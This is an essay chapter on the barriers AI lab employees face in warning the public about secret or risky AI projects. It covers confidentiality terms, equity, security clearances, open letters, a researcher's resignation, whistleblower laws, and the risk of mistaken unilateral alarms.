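Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning that the German bomb project had failed, but security officers barred him from telling his colleagues why. Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues at RAND could have resigned at any time, but they did not know that there was no missile gap.

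A researcher can leave a secret project without saying why, but outsiders learn very little from a silent departure. Researchers change jobs often, so outsiders can't easily tell whether someone left in horror or for better pay.

### Confidentiality terms and shares

When Kokotajlo, who later wrote the essay against secret AGI projects, left OpenAI in 2024, he had to choose between keeping nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned and being free to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. Vox reported in May 2024 that people who signed could not mention that the agreement existed, so the public could not tell whether former employees who stayed quiet had no complaints or were bound by the agreement. After the press coverage, OpenAI released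 most former staff from the promise.

Such terms can work even when no court would enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting problems because they don't know the agreements are unenforceable. American securities law makes it an offence to impose a silencing agreement, whether or not it silences anyone. One company paid an $18 million penalty under that rule in 2024. No federal rule does the same for warnings about AI safety, but California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to use contracts that stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

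Shares give employers another hold over their staff. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported median total pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Staff of a private company can usually sell their shares, in this case worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year, only when the company arranges a sale. An employee may therefore have several years' salary tied up in a firm she wants to criticise. Many researchers also depend on their employer for a work visa, so losing the job could mean leaving the country.

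It is difficult to prove that a company punished someone for objecting. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she had opposed a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can most of her former colleagues, who have to guess what would happen if they objected too.

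### Secrecy agreements with the government

If a government took over an AI project or classified it, staff who spoke out would risk prison as well as a lawsuit. Before seeing classified information, Americans sign Standard Form 312, in which they promise not to reveal it to anyone unauthorised. The promise lasts for life unless the government releases them in writing. Many people who work with intelligence also agree to let officials review anything they write about it before publication. In 1980, the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up his earnings from a book he had published without this review, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets.

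A clearance is also a qualification for future work. An engineer who loses hers may be shut out of every project in her specialism, and she can't tell a new employer what the dispute was about.

One advantage of classified work over company work is that the nondisclosure form leaves intact the laws that protect reports to Congress and to inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside agencies. Those reports can concern a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. But the recipient needs authorisation too, and a special access programme may be open to very few people. In a waived programme, an engineer might be able to report to only eight legislators in Congress, and she may have no way to identify them.

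### Doubts that colleagues cannot see

People are more willing to object when they know others agree with them. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI, after the US government pressured Anthropic to relax its own limits. They accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their reason for writing: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

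Compartmentation can keep staff in this position even if no one intends it. Suppose 80 of the 200 people on a project privately think it should stop, and each would say so if she knew four others would join her. If everyone can talk freely, all 80 will probably object. If the project is instead split into 25 closed teams of eight, with the doubters spread among them at random, only about four teams would have at least five doubters. About 23 people would then object, and each group would think it was alone. The other 57 would say nothing, and their leaders might sincerely report that most staff were content.

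The open letter on pacing, which eventually gathered more than 1,300 signatures, was partly an attempt to solve this problem. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees passed it around before publication. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. A private survey would not have achieved this, because each employee would have learned only her own answer.

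### What the July 2026 letter could disclose

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could state publicly that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged each of them from slowing down alone. They could also comment in a personal capacity. They did not describe unreleased models, share internal measurements of research pace, or show how close any company was to automation. Their confidentiality agreements would presumably have prevented them from doing so.

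Some comments hinted at more, as when Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big gains in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. Readers might infer that such gains had become easy to find, but they could not check. METR's figures on Anthropic, published more than three months later, gave the public much better evidence of the same acceleration.

Signing the letter was fairly safe, since Anthropic's chief executive signed it and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. It therefore shows little about what happens to staff who contradict their leaders. Even so, most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces one count from the day of publication, in which 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind had signed. The figures are rough because the staff totals came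 from LinkedIn, and some employees who didn't sign may not have seen the letter.

So many people signed the letter partly because it called only for tools to slow development down if that became necessary, not for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found that the signatories disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that vague phrases such as "emerging risks" hid how frightened some of the signatories were. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. Both points seem right to me, since a letter that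 more than a thousand people from rival companies can sign will be weaker than what many of them believe.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, left Anthropic in September 2026 so that he could say more. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that when he left, he wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly".

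He could describe his own opinions and the atmosphere at work. According to the extracts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press but admit their fear in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, and that people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

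His posts named none of these executives and contained no test results or details of unreleased models, so readers had to take most of his account on trust. He also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected that pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. His account is useful testimony about how a race claim works inside a company, but it isn't evidence of a particular failure.

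Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. That made it harder to dismiss his warning as advertising for Anthropic's technology. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had also criticised OpenAI, so it is hard to see how he would profit.

Coxon's posts drew a public reply that a quiet resignation could not have drawn. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger, who was more senior than Coxon, stayed in his job, so the public also heard similar concerns from someone still at the company. Neither man could have said any of this publicly about a project whose existence was secret.

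### Why automation weakens refusal

Automated research reduces the number of people whose cooperation a large project needs. If each member of a project has a 2 per cent chance of warning outsiders about it, somebody in a project of 500 almost certainly will. With 30 members, the chance that anyone does is about 45 per cent. If the leaders choose those 30 for their loyalty and each has only a 0.5 per cent chance of speaking out, the chance that anyone does falls to 14 per cent.

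Refusing to work also has less effect once AI can do the work. If 50 of a company's 500 research engineers stopped work today, its next model would probably be late, but if AI could do their jobs, the company could make up for their absence with more computing power and little delay. The few people whose approval the project still needed, such as someone who had to authorise each new internal deployment, might have more influence than any engineer has now, but they would also be the people its leaders had picked most carefully.

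Staff who want conditions on automated research have a reason to ask for them soon, because a threat to withhold their work would be much less effective once Claude, which already leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, could lead most of it. Coxon urged researchers to use the moment to demand different terms rather than shrug and say that it was happening anyway. The letter's signatories asked the government for help and did not threaten to withhold their work.

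### What the law protects

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared came from legal activity. They asked companies to drop such terms, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after that had failed.

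| Protection | Status | Lawful but dangerous conduct | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn" letter | A request to companies, from 2024 | Covered, and the main reason for the letter | Not addressed |
| Older whistleblower laws for private companies | In force | Mostly not covered | No special route |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Covered only if the danger could be catastrophic | No special route, and lawful federal activity falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk |
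| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | Covered if the employer fails to respond appropriately | Not mentioned |
| Company reporting policies | Vary by company | Covered if the company chooses | Cannot authorise anyone to reveal secrets |

Older whistleblower laws protect employees unevenly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies, but only if their warning involves something like securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, although Sayidali and colleagues identify New York's as an exception.

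SB 53 goes further, but it protects an employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law only if the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law also limits these protections to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

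The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would let current and former employees and contractors report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety or national security, without showing that anyone had broken the law. They could go to a regulator, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or a manager. They could also report weak security that might let a foreign government steal a model. No contract could take these rights away. Workers who faced retaliation could win back their jobs and twice the pay they had lost.

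The bill covers an employer's failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues argue that this wording would require a whistleblower to prove both the danger and the poor response. A company could claim that almost any response, such as a new committee, was appropriate.

The bill also does not expressly protect either an engineer who refuses an order or an outside evaluator who finds that a company has hidden a test result. It does not protect warnings to the press or the public, so it would not have covered Coxon's posts. It is unclear whether lost pay would include shares.

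Its remedies could also come too late. A dismissed employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court only if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. That six-month wait is as long as a secret sprint in the middle of Kokotajlo's range. Gitau and colleagues propose letting courts order a company to keep her in her job while the case continues, which would help her but would not by itself slow the project.

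The bill's omission matters for classified work because the bill protects only "lawful" acts. An engineer who described a classified project to an official without the right authorisation would probably be breaking the law and so would not be protected. Even Gitau and colleagues, who want the bill to protect some public warnings, would exclude classified information. I think that exclusion is right, but it makes it more important that someone outside the project has both the clearance to hear an objection and the authority to act on it.

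Congress had not passed Senator Chuck Grassley's AI whistleblower bill by 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried to speed up its passage in late September. In June he had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but in July the Senate voted against opening debate on its version of the defence bill, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on catastrophic risk, could replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The survival of California's whistleblower protections would depend on the act's final wording.

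Company policies can change faster than laws. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline for staff. A good internal channel may be the quickest way to get a flaw fixed, but the company writes the rules and decides what to do with each report. If its leaders have chosen to run a secret sprint, a complaint about it will end up with those same leaders.

### Whether a careful person should stay

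A conscientious employee may do more good by staying, since her replacement might care less about safety. Suppose a reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw and her replacement would have only a 5 per cent chance. If an outside investigation would find the flaw half the time, her resignation improves the odds of finding it only if it has at least a 32 per cent chance of causing an investigation. A public warning might have that effect but a silent departure would not, so a safety reviewer has a good reason to stay if the project can gag people who leave.

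The argument for staying is weaker for someone whose work makes models more capable. If a pretraining researcher leaves, the project slows somewhat until it finds a replacement, whose attitude to safety may make little difference to the work. Like a race claim, the argument also relies on the belief that somebody worse will do the job anyway. If everyone on a project believes this, nobody leaves, even if leaving together would have stopped the project.

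Hirschman noticed that when an organisation does public harm, its members can't escape the harm by leaving, and the worse things get, the more each feels she must stay to prevent something worse. He had in mind American officials who disliked the Vietnam War but did not resign. An employee can protect herself a little from this trap by writing down in advance what would make her leave and showing the note to a colleague she trusts. The note might include, for example, an order to use a model internally before the safety team has tested it.

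### Leaks and mistaken alarms

Whistleblowers can also help rivals, for example by publishing a training method to prove that a project exists. This is a strong reason to send most warnings to officials who can keep them confidential, but not to forbid warnings altogether. If Pozen is right that dissenters with nobody to approach are more likely to go to the press, closing a project's official channels may also cause leaks.

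The most difficult objection is that people who see only part of a project will sometimes be wrong about it. Suppose a project is sound, but each of its 100 members has an independent 5 per cent chance of concluding that it is dangerous and going public. The chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one person can act alone, the most mistaken member may decide for everyone.

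An independent check would reduce the problem. If alarmed employees first consulted experts, who talked nine in ten of the mistaken ones out of their alarm, the chance of a false public warning would fall to about 39 per cent. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, runs a service called Third Opinion that works somewhat like this. An insider can put questions anonymously to independent experts, whom she helps to choose, without revealing confidential information. The experts can therefore judge whether a kind of test result would be alarming, but they can't examine the result itself.

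A sceptic with clearance could examine the result, just as such sceptics could check a race claim for staff. An engineer who expected an honest answer from that person would have much less reason to act on her own partial evidence.
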